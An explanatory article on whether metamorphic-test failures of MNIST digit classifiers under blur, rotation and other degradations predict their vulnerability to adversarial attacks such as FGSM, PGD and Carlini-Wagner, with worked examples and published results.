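# Do Metamorphic Test Failures Predict Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples in Image Classifiers?

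## What metamorphic tests and adversarial examples each show about a classifier

Metamorphic testing and adversarial attacks are two ways of finding images that an image classifier gets wrong. In a metamorphic test, a tester changes an image in a way that shouldn't affect its label, such as blurring it or rotating it a few degrees, and checks whether the classifier still outputs the same label. In an adversarial attack, an attacker uses the classifier itself to find a small change that makes it misclassify the image. Metamorphic tests are usually easier to run because they need no search and no access to the classifier's internals. If their failures also showed where a classifier is vulnerable to attack, testers could use them in place of adversarial attacks.

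### Classifiers, digits and clothes

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each class on a fixed list, then labels the image with the highest-scoring class. For example, a digit classifier computes ten scores, and it labels a picture of a 4 correctly when the score for 4 is the highest. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. A small positive margin means that the label is correct but a small change in the scores could make it wrong.

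Experiments on digits usually use MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals. LeCun, Cortes and Burges report in *The MNIST Database* that it has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with values from 0 (background) to 255 (ink). Researchers who study attacks usually divide these values by 255, and all the distances below use that 0-to-1 scale. Census Bureau employees wrote half of the digits and high-school students wrote the other half, and no writer appears in both the training set and the test set.

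According to that page, every MNIST digit is centred on its centre of mass, so a classifier trained on plain MNIST has seen no off-centre digits, and shifting an image by a few pixels tests whether it can handle them. The first 5,000 test images are also cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so testing on only the first thousand will overstate how well the classifier performs.

MNIST digits are easy to classify. LeCun and colleagues list error rates from 12% for a plain linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 neural networks, and people recognise essentially all of the digits, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). This makes MNIST useful here, because both kinds of test need a true label that is beyond dispute, but it is also a reason to check any finding on a harder dataset. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a replacement with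 the same image size, file format and split. It contains 70,000 pictures of clothes, shoes and bags from the online retailer Zalando, in ten classes. One support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) in the paper's comparison gets 97.3% of the digits right but only 89.7% of the fashion images. Researchers still use both datasets, for example as benchmarks for a quantum learning method in *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026).

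### Testing without the right answer

Testing a program normally means comparing its output with the right answer, which is often unknown. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. The oracle is whatever makes that distinction.

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses a program that computes sines to illustrate how to find bugs without knowing the correct output. Suppose the program outputs −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program again on π − 12 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. Matching outputs don't prove the program correct, because a program that outputs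 0 for every input would also pass.

The equation in the example is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a stated way. The number 12 is the source input and π − 12 is the follow-up input. Programmers had checked numerical identities like this before, but the general method and its name come from a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), *Metamorphic Testing*. They started from the observation that testers usually do nothing further with a test that passes. One of their examples is a binary search program with a wrong index in a single line. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the target 25, it correctly outputs position 6. Follow-up searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, both fail and expose the bug. The method has since spread well beyond numerical code. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment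 of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, review 93 studies that combine it with language models, where there is often no single right answer.

For a digit classifier, a typical metamorphic relation is that a slightly rotated 4 is still a 4. We can write this as f(c(x)) = f(x), where f is the classifier, x the source image and c(x) the rotated copy, called the follow-up image. MNIST's labels solve the oracle problem for the source images, but nobody has labelled the rotated copies, so the relation supplies their labels. *PSALM* (2025) points out that metamorphic testing is also applicable where no oracle problem exists. When the classifier labels the source image correctly and the follow-up image wrongly, the result is a misrecognition. A classifier that outputs "4" for every image never produces one, so a misrecognition rate means little without the accuracy on source images.

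The digit relation is weaker than the sine relation, which is a theorem. The 2018 review *Metamorphic Testing*, by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property, meaning one that follows logically from the algorithm the program is supposed to carry out. The digit relation does not meet that definition. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, and the angle at which it stops being a 6 is a matter of judgement. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) allows for relations that are only expected properties. A violation of one of those need not mean there is a mistake in the code, because the training data may have held too few tilted digits.

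The relevant changes are image degradations, such as blur, noise, rotation and other effects that cameras, scanners or handling produce. The tester picks them without reference to the classifier.

### Errors that someone went looking for

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network classified correctly and looked for the shortest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

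$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here m is the number of pixels, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. Solving this exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used an approximate search. It worked on every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. An image's minimum adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on it. A search can overestimate this distance by missing a smaller change, but cannot underestimate it.

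In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fixed a limit on how much an image could change, called the perturbation budget (ε), and tried to do as much damage as possible within it. They applied the limit to each pixel because an image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than that even when they affect every pixel. On MNIST they allowed a much larger change, ε = 0.25, because the pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and people can still read the digits easily. The error rate reached 99.9% on a simple linear classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, a type of neural network. They attributed the effect to networks behaving too much like linear functions. The cause is still disputed, and the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025)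 gives superposition as a rival explanation.

The two papers measure the size of a change to an image differently. L2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
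| Original | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | | |
| Every pixel changed by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel changed by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both altered images are equally far from the original in L2, but an L-infinity budget of 0.1 permits only the first. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the gap between the L2 and L-infinity distances grows with the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, while the L-infinity distance is still 0.1.

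Neither distance matches human eyesight very well. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out that a slightly rotated or shifted image looks much the same to a person but can be far from the original by these measures. If a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall moves one pixel to the side, 20 pixels go from 1 to 0 and 20 others go from 0 to 1. The L-infinity distance is then 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √40, about 6.3. The adversarial changes that Szegedy and colleagues found for several small MNIST networks averaged about 0.06 per pixel, which is an L2 length of about 1.7. An everyday degradation can therefore be several times farther from the source image than an adversarial example is, which is reason to be cautious about assuming that the two tests probe the same weakness.

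### Average error and worst-case error

The deeper difference is in how the change gets picked. A tester who applies degradations is sampling: the changes come from a list drawn up in advance, and the classifier fails on some share of them. An attacker searches for the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give a formula for each, in terms of accuracy. Rewritten as error rates, they are:

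$$E_{\text{average}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))\neq y\big)\Big]$$

$$E_{\text{worst}}(\varepsilon)=P_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\Big)$$

In both, x is an image with true label y, drawn from the data D. In the first, c is a degradation drawn from a collection C, ideally with its real-world frequency. In the second, δ is any change within the budget, and p specifies the distance used to measure it. Hendrycks and Dietterich print their minimum over δ outside the probability, which read literally would mean that all images share one change. The version here allows a different change for each image, as attackers normally do. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still gets right after the strongest attack tried. Since an attack can miss changes that would fool the classifier,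 robust accuracy can overstate the true worst-case accuracy but can't understate it.

A classifier's error rate on images with random noise can be very different from its error rate on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks that misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of the MNIST test digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel raised the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Changes of about the same average size, found by a search specific to each network, raised it to 100%.

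Noise and searched changes look very different, so comparing them can confound the type of change with how it was chosen. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this by varying only the method of choosing, using rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels throughout. Their standard MNIST network classified 99.31% of the unaltered test digits correctly. Accuracy was 94.23% with one random rotation and shift per image, and 73.32% with the worst of ten random tries. When they tried a grid of 775 combinations on each image and counted an error if any of them fooled the network, accuracy fell to 26.02%.

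If every degradation in C stays within the budget, the average error cannot exceed the worst-case error, because a perfect search would find every failure that sampling finds. This inequality holds for errors of 2.4% and 100%, but it would also hold for 2.4% and 3%. It is not guaranteed for rotations and shifts, which exceed any normal pixel budget. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether one error predicts the other.

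### Three meanings of "predicts"

Experiments can address three separate claims here, and people easily slide from one to another.

One claim is that, for a single classifier, the source images that lead to misrecognitions have smaller minimum adversarial distances than the rest. The figures from Engstrom and colleagues suggest that some images are more fragile than others. If every digit had the same 5.8% chance of failing on each random rotation and shift, ten tries would have cut accuracy to about 55%. It fell only to 73%, so the failures must be concentrated in particular digits. The rotation data don't show whether those digits are also more vulnerable to tiny pixel changes.

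Another claim is that, among many classifiers, those with more misrecognitions have lower robust accuracy. Each classifier is then one observation, however many images it has processed. The claim about images could hold within every network even if networks with more misrecognitions had higher robust accuracy. This could happen if one network resisted pixel changes unusually well but handled rotation unusually badly, while the same digits failed first on both tests.

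The last claim concerns whether retraining a classifier to remove one kind of failure also removes the other. Early results were discouraging in both directions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise added to each pixel, and these networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Training on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Engstrom and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks and found it less accurate than the standard network on random rotations and shifts (88.02% against 94.23%) and far less accurate under the grid search (1.20% against 26.02%). Yet when they trained a network on random rotations and shifts, its accuracy under the grid search rose to 95.79%. Training on sampled changes therefore did protect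 against a search when the search was limited to the same family of changes.

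## Finding misrecognitions in a digit classifier

All three claims depend on a count of misrecognitions, and testers have a lot of freedom in how they arrive at one. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose source images that the classifier already labels correctly.
2. Choose the degradations and how strongly to apply each one.
3. Apply them to make the follow-up images.
4. Check that a person would still read the same digit in the follow-up images.
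5. Run the classifier on the follow-up images and count the wrong labels.

A few lines of code can make and classify the images, but choosing how strongly to transform them and checking their labels take judgement. Published experiments differ most on these two points.

### Ten printed digits, 7,290 copies

A small experiment by Wildandyawan and Nishi (2020), in *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring*, follows most of this procedure. They trained three classifiers on MNIST: a plain network with two hidden layers, a version of LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network, which slides filters across the image to pick up local patterns), and a smaller version of VGG16, a deeper convolutional network. They made their own source images, one for each digit from 0 to 9 in the font PT Sans Narrow, instead of taking them from MNIST. They chose this font because all three classifiers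 labelled all ten images correctly.

They then combined six alterations, each with three levels: horizontal blur, vertical blur, noise, shear (slanting the digit), rotation and erosion (thinning its strokes). Every combination gives 3⁶ = 729 variants per digit, or 7,290 images in total, which their program produced in about 42 minutes.

The second kind of alteration, which they proposed themselves, changes the lengths of a digit's strokes. They divided each digit into one, two or three line segments and varied the length of each segment at both ends. The total of 3,906 images is consistent with three settings at each end, which gives 9 variants for a digit with one segment, 81 for two and 729 for three.

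| Network | Six alterations (7,290 images) | Stroke lengths (3,906 images) | Both sets pooled (11,196 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 1,954 (26.80%) | 1,515 (38.79%) | 3,469 (30.98%) |
| LeNet-5 | 1,556 (21.34%) | 1,522 (38.97%) | 3,078 (27.49%) |
| VGG16-style | 1,582 (21.70%) | 1,514 (38.76%) | 3,096 (27.65%) |

Wildandyawan and Nishi stress that the pooled set found 89% more misrecognitions on average than the six alterations alone. This increase is less impressive than it sounds, because the pooled counts are the sums of the other two columns and the pooled set has 54% more images.

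It's a bit odd that three quite different networks failed on almost the same number of stroke-length images, with only eight between the highest count and the lowest. Perhaps some of the images no longer looked like the original digit, and all three networks failed on those. Wildandyawan and Nishi don't report any check by human readers, so it's hard to tell. The digits 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 account for 93% of the stroke-length images, while 6 and 9 contribute nine images each, so the 39% failure rate mostly reflects those five digits.

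A bigger problem is that the 7,290 images are variants of ten pictures, so the effective sample size is probably much smaller. A 4 that fails at one level of blur will probably fail at the next level too. If the images were independent, the standard error on the average failure rate of 23.28% would be about half a percentage point. If all the variants of each digit passed or failed together, there would effectively be ten cases, and the standard error would be about 13 percentage points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between, but estimating it would take a breakdown by digit, which the published totals don't include. The gap of 26 images between LeNet-5 and the VGG16-style network is too small to be meaningful.

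Wildandyawan and Nishi ran no adversarial attacks, so their counts alone can't show whether networks with more misrecognitions are easier to attack. To find out, someone would have to retrain the networks, attack them, and guess the strengths of the alterations, which the paper doesn't give.

### Fifteen degradations of handwritten digits

Mu and Gilmer (2019) started from handwriting instead. For *MNIST-C*, they applied degradations to the MNIST test set and published the results as a fixed benchmark, so that everyone could test on the same images. They collected 31 candidate degradations from the research literature and kept 15 using four criteria. Each degradation had to lower the accuracy of ordinary networks, leave the digit readable, resemble something that could happen in practice, and add a kind of failure that the others didn't already cover. To judge the last criterion, they trained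 networks on various mixtures of the 31 and dropped degradations that looked alike or affected networks in much the same way.

Mu and Gilmer also tuned the strength of each degradation until it exposed weaknesses in convolutional networks, so the error rates on MNIST-C don't estimate how often a classifier would fail on real scanned digits. Like an attacker, they searched for settings that cause errors, but they did so for networks in general and not separately for each image.

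An ordinary convolutional network in their experiments misclassified 0.78% of the unaltered test digits. Its error rates on the degraded ones were:

| Degradation | Effect on the image | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | Shifts the digit off centre | 43.67% |
| Canny edges | Replaces strokes with their outlines | 32.83% |
| Stripe | Inverts a vertical band in the middle | 8.53% |
| Fog | Adds haze | 8.32% |
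| Zigzag | Draws a zigzag over the digit | 8.21% |
| Motion blur | Smears along a line | 6.33% |
| Rotate | Turns the digit | 6.27% |
| Glass blur | Shuffles nearby pixels | 5.99% |
| Impulse noise | Adds random noise | 4.80% |
| Scale | Changes the digit's size | 3.99% |
| Brightness | Brightens the image | 2.68% |
| Shear | Slants the digit | 2.32% |
| Spatter | Covers small patches with splotches | 2.24% |
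| Dotted line | Draws a dotted line over the digit | 1.91% |
| Shot noise | Adds random noise of another kind | 1.74% |

The average error rate on the degraded digits is 9.3%, about twelve times the rate on unaltered digits. (Mu and Gilmer give an average accuracy of 91.21%, but that includes the unaltered images as a sixteenth row.) Translation and Canny edges cause more than half of the errors, and without them the average falls to 4.9%. Translation is a fair test, and the errors it causes are unsurprising because MNIST's training digits are all centred. Canny edges are harder to defend as realistic. It isn't obvious how a person or a scanner would reduce a handwritten 5 to its outline, though Mu and Gilmer list Canny edges as a physical modification of the image.

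Mu and Gilmer also tested whether training on some degradations improves accuracy on others. When they trained the ordinary network further on all but one of the 31 candidate degradations, its average accuracy on the one left out rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. When the stripe was left out, accuracy on it fell from 91.47% to 75.36%. Failures on one degradation can evidently be quite separate from failures on another, so a classifier's total number of failures depends heavily on which degradations are tested. Networks trained against adversarial attacks did worse on the benchmark than the ordinary network.

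### Choices that change the count

Failure rates depend most on the strength of the alterations. Almost any classifier will fail often if the tester blurs the images enough, so we can learn very little about which classifiers are better by comparing a failure rate of 23% in one paper with 9% in another. Failure rates are comparable only when the tests use the same alterations at the same strengths.

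Combining alterations also raises the number of misrecognitions. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rule that if alterations act independently, their accuracies multiply. If one alteration leaves 90% of images correctly classified and another leaves 80%, both together should leave 72%. By the same rule, six alterations that each leave 95% correct would leave 74% correct when combined. Wildandyawan and Nishi's failure rates of 21% to 27% are therefore compatible with six individually mild alterations. If one of their three levels meant "no change", a typical image had four alterations at once; otherwise every image had six.

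Real alterations often interact, so the multiplication rule can be wrong. Arif and colleagues tested a LeNet-5 network with 98.4% accuracy on MNIST under brightness, zoom, motion blur and shear. As they combined more of these alterations, accuracy fell and varied more between combinations. Three alterations at six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations. They ran the 91 with at most two alterations and trained a second model on the results to predict the results for the other 125. Across five image and language tasks, this approach predicted overall robustness to within 7 percentage points. It saves computing time on large models, though a digit classifier is small enough to test on every combination.

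The source images also matter because printed digits are unfamiliar to a network trained on handwriting, even without blurring. All three networks read the chosen font correctly, so the margins are positive, but they could still be small enough for slight alterations to cause errors. Handwritten sources avoid this mismatch and supply thousands of different digit images instead of ten. Wildandyawan and Nishi asked four people to make test images by hand, mainly to compare speed. Each person produced an average of 456 images in 40 minutes, and the networks misrecognised about 20% of them.

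Then there is the question of what to count. Let S be the set of correctly classified source images, C the set of alterations, and y(x) the true label of source image x. Two natural failure rates are:

$$R_{\text{variants}}=\frac{1}{|S|\,|C|}\sum_{x\in S}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\big[f(c(x))\neq y(x)\big]$$

$$R_{\text{sources}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(c(x))\neq y(x)\ \text{for some } c\in C\big]$$

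The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. R_variants is the share of follow-up images that fail, and R_sources is the share of source images with at least one failing follow-up. R_sources can't be lower than R_variants, and it can only rise as the tester tries more alterations. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a tool called DeepHunter on a LeNet-5 network, using only digits that the network classified correctly. DeepHunter repeatedly alters images and favours those that activate parts of the network that earlier tests had not reached. It found a misclassified variant for 71.4% of the source digits, but the network misclassified only 38.24% of all the variants generated. The first rate is nearly twice the second, so readers could misjudge how fragile the network is if they don't know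 which rate they are reading.

Finally, a tester can search for failures instead of working through a fixed grid. In *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, Spieker and Gotlieb (2019) used a learning algorithm that picks an alteration for each image and updates its choices based on whether the classifier's label changes. The algorithm chose from seven alterations, including rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, in steps of 5. For rotation and shear, it received larger rewards for failures caused by smaller changes, starting at 10,000 points for a failure at 5 degrees and halving with each further step.

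They tested this on colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The classifier's accuracy was 96.6% on the original photographs, 72.9% when they chose alterations at random, and 54.0% when the algorithm chose them. Some of their alterations wouldn't work on digits. Turning the photographs upside down caused the most errors, but doing that to a 6 makes it a 9. They also counted any change of label as a failure, even when the classifier had been wrong about the original photograph, so not all of their failures are misrecognitions in the sense used here.

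The smallest failing rotation is an attractive measure for a single digit because, like the minimum adversarial distance, it is graded rather than pass or fail. Finding it for a digit classifier doesn't require a learning algorithm. Trying all 36 angles on all 10,000 MNIST test images takes 360,000 classifications, which is quick on a small network. But searching makes the test more like an attack, and the grid search by Engstrom and colleagues showed how much that can lower accuracy. If a searched failure rate predicted adversarial vulnerability, part of the reason could be that both measures are based on the worst case. A tester who wants to know whether ordinary degradations are enough to predict vulnerability should also record the failure rate on a fixed list of them.

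### When the alteration changes the digit

A misrecognition only counts against the classifier if the true label has stayed the same. Rotating a 6 too far can change its label, but so can subtler transformations. Erosion removes thin strokes first, so an 8 with a faint left side can end up as a 3. A classifier that outputs "3" for that image is correct, but an automatic count records an error.

Mu and Gilmer checked for this by looking through the images. They report that a person could easily read most of the digits the ordinary network got wrong, though some may not have been easy to read.

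A more systematic approach is to measure what people can read and only hold the classifier to that. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, did this for photographs with about 2,000 participants. They showed each image for 200 milliseconds and asked whether it contained a car. For each of eight alterations, including noise, blur, brightness and frost, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, with five people judging each image. They scored the visible change in an image as

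$$\Delta_v = 1-\text{VIF}$$

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 for an undamaged copy. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, score 0. They then looked for the value of Δ_v at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost on photographs from the large ImageNet collection, the limit was 0.84. A classifier meets the requirement if its accuracy on altered images up to that limit is no lower than on the originals.

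None of the 13 classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The classifiers lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet photographs, but losses on CIFAR-10 ranged from under 1 to 8 points.

The idea would suit digits well, but MNIST would need its own experiment because the limits vary between datasets. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues designed their score for changes such as noise, blur and contrast, and didn't test rotation. For rotated digits, it would make more sense to measure the limit in degrees, separately for each digit, because a 0 can turn much further than a 6 before anyone misreads it. Even then, a limit describes average performance, and some images within it will be unreadable.

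The question people are asked also matters. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people judge images from five tools that generate failing tests. The MNIST images all started as a 5, and the assessors chose among the ten digits and "not a handwritten digit". Depending on the tool, 81% to 100% of the images were recognisable digits. But only 54% and 58% of the recognisable digits were still a 5 for the two tools that make new images with a generative model, compared with 92% to 99% for the other three. So asking "Is this image a digit?", as *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) did, wouldn't catch a 5 that had turned into a clear 6.

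Degradations such as blur are simpler than generated images and probably change fewer labels, but the more recent results don't suggest that anyone can skip the check:

- For *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors judged generated MNIST images that had caused errors. When the generator ran without a constraint to keep its images typical, only 11 of 25 were valid examples of the intended digit.
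- In *DILLEMA* (2025), by contrast, only 1 of 300 altered ImageNet photographs had lost its label.
- *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers text instead of images. Of 967 apparent failures checked by hand, 62% were real, and the most common cause of false alarms was a faulty alteration of the input.

Automatic checks would take less work, but they also make errors. Riccio and Tonella tried a validator that learns what MNIST images look like and rejects anything unusual. It accepted only 37% of the images from the tool DLFuzz, although people had recognised a digit in all of them. This is probably because DLFuzz leaves faint marks on MNIST's black background. Such a validator would reject many readable but noisy digits, which are needed for metamorphic testing.

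Image-quality scores are a partial substitute at best. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) found that VIF had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgements of validity on an industrial dataset. The correlation for mean squared error, which is based on the same pixel differences as L2 distance, was −0.23. Arif and colleagues used a different score and found that a recognisable image and an unrecognisable one could have the same value.

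For a digit classifier, the safest check is still to show people a random sample of follow-up images without the source label or the classifier's answer. They should be able to pick any digit, "not a digit" or "unsure". *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) treats the share of "unsure" answers as a separate measure of ambiguity. The sample should include images for which the classifier's answer matches the source label, because the automatic count misses errors among them. For example, an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a classifier that still outputs "6" is wrong but is counted as correct.

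A misrecognition that survives this check is a real error, though not necessarily a mistake in the code. In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) looked for coding mistakes using relations they could prove a correct implementation must satisfy. For example, if a tester rearranges the pixels of every training and test image in the same way and retrains a support vector machine on them, the retrained model must give every digit the same label and score as before. Their relations caught 71% of the bugs they planted in two image classifiers. A blurred 4 that the classifier labels as a 9 doesn't prove that the code has a bug, but it does show that the trained classifier is wrong on that input, which is the kind of failure to compare with adversarial examples.

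## Measuring how easily the same classifier can be attacked

To compare misrecognitions with adversarial vulnerability, a tester also has to attack the same trained network, starting from the same source images. Attack results are harder to trust than misrecognition counts, because an attack can fail to find a change that would have fooled the network.

### Following the gradient

Most attacks use the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. It is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

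$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here L(x, y) is the loss on image x with true label y, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive or negative. Every pixel value therefore changes by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Take a two-class classifier that looks at four pixels and has the margin −2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ − 2.2. Lowering the margin raises the loss, so FGSM moves each pixel against the sign of its weight:

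| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weight | −2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | |
| Change with ε = 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Altered image | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The margin is now negative, so the label is wrong. There are 16 ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.1, and this is the only one that causes an error. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the reduction in the margin grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity distance stays at ε, so an attacker can reduce the margin far more in an image with 784 pixels.

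FGSM is exact for this classifier because its gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and the projection Π brings back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the 0-to-1 range. With α = 0.04, pixel 1 in the example goes from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.28. The third step would take it to 0.32, but the projection reduces it to 0.3. The margin falls from 0.6 to 0.32, then 0.04, then −0.1.

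An attacker can also restart PGD from several random points within the budget and keep any adversarial example it finds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an MNIST network against PGD and then attacked it with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The network classified 98.8% of the unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by about six points compared with the strongest of these attacks. FGSM was enough to defeat an ordinarily trained network of the same design, cutting its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

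### Finding the smallest change

Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, with no fixed budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes one such attack, DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, steps towards the point where the label would change, and repeats until it does. For the four-pixel classifier, one step is enough. The shortest L2 distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the L2 length of the weights, 0.6/√15 = 0.155. The change is (+0.08, −0.04, −0.12, +0.04), which alters the pixels with large weights most. The FGSM change above is longer, with an L2 length of 0.2.

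Carlini and Wagner's own attack balances the size of the change against progress towards a chosen wrong class t:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x+\delta)-Z_t(x+\delta),\,0\Big)$$

Z_i is the score the network gives class i before converting the scores to probabilities. The second term is positive until class t has the highest score, then becomes zero. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image, and if c is too large, it changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search over c, trying 20 values with up to 10,000 gradient steps each.

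To find the nearest error, the attacker runs this attack for each of the nine wrong digits and keeps the result closest to the original image. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST experiments, the average L2 distance was 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit and 6.03 for the hardest, so targeting only one arbitrary digit could make an image seem much more robust than it is.

Newer attacks do the same job with fewer steps. Different attacks do best on different images, so it makes sense to run several and keep the shortest distance found for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built such combinations from seven attack methods and tested them on colour photographs.

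### Robust accuracy or a distance for each image

With a minimum distance d(x) for each of N images, the robust accuracy at any budget follows directly:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big]$$

The reverse doesn't work, because a robust accuracy of 60% at one budget doesn't show how close the attack came to succeeding on the images that were still classified correctly.

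Most published scores are still robust accuracies at one perturbation budget, usually measured with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a minimum-distance attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy more than PGD alone. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

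Combining the attacks can matter even more. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face-recognition network with a privacy defence kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each of two versions of PGD. Its accuracy against all four together was 0%.

That zero also shows why a fixed attack budget works poorly in a prediction study. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushes nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. If someone attacked Wildandyawan and Nishi's three digit-recognition networks at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, all three would likely score at or near zero, leaving no differences for their misrecognition rates to predict. Images within each network would also be hard to tell apart, because almost all would fail at that budget and almost all would survive a tiny one.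 Measuring the minimum distance at which each image fails avoids both problems, because it still distinguishes an image that fails at 0.05 from one that fails at 0.12.

A tester could pick a budget in between, but the choice can change the ranking of classifiers. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the L2 ranking as the budget varied. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at four budgets. Using several budgets helps compare classifiers but still sorts the images into only a few groups.

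Minimum distances take longer to compute, and their error differs from image to image. Carlini and Wagner found that their rule for choosing c gave a distance within 5% of the best they could find 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. Errors like these change the ranking of images with similar distances and will usually weaken a correlation. AutoAttack can catch some of these errors, because if it fools the network on an image at budget ε, any recorded distance above ε for that image is too large.

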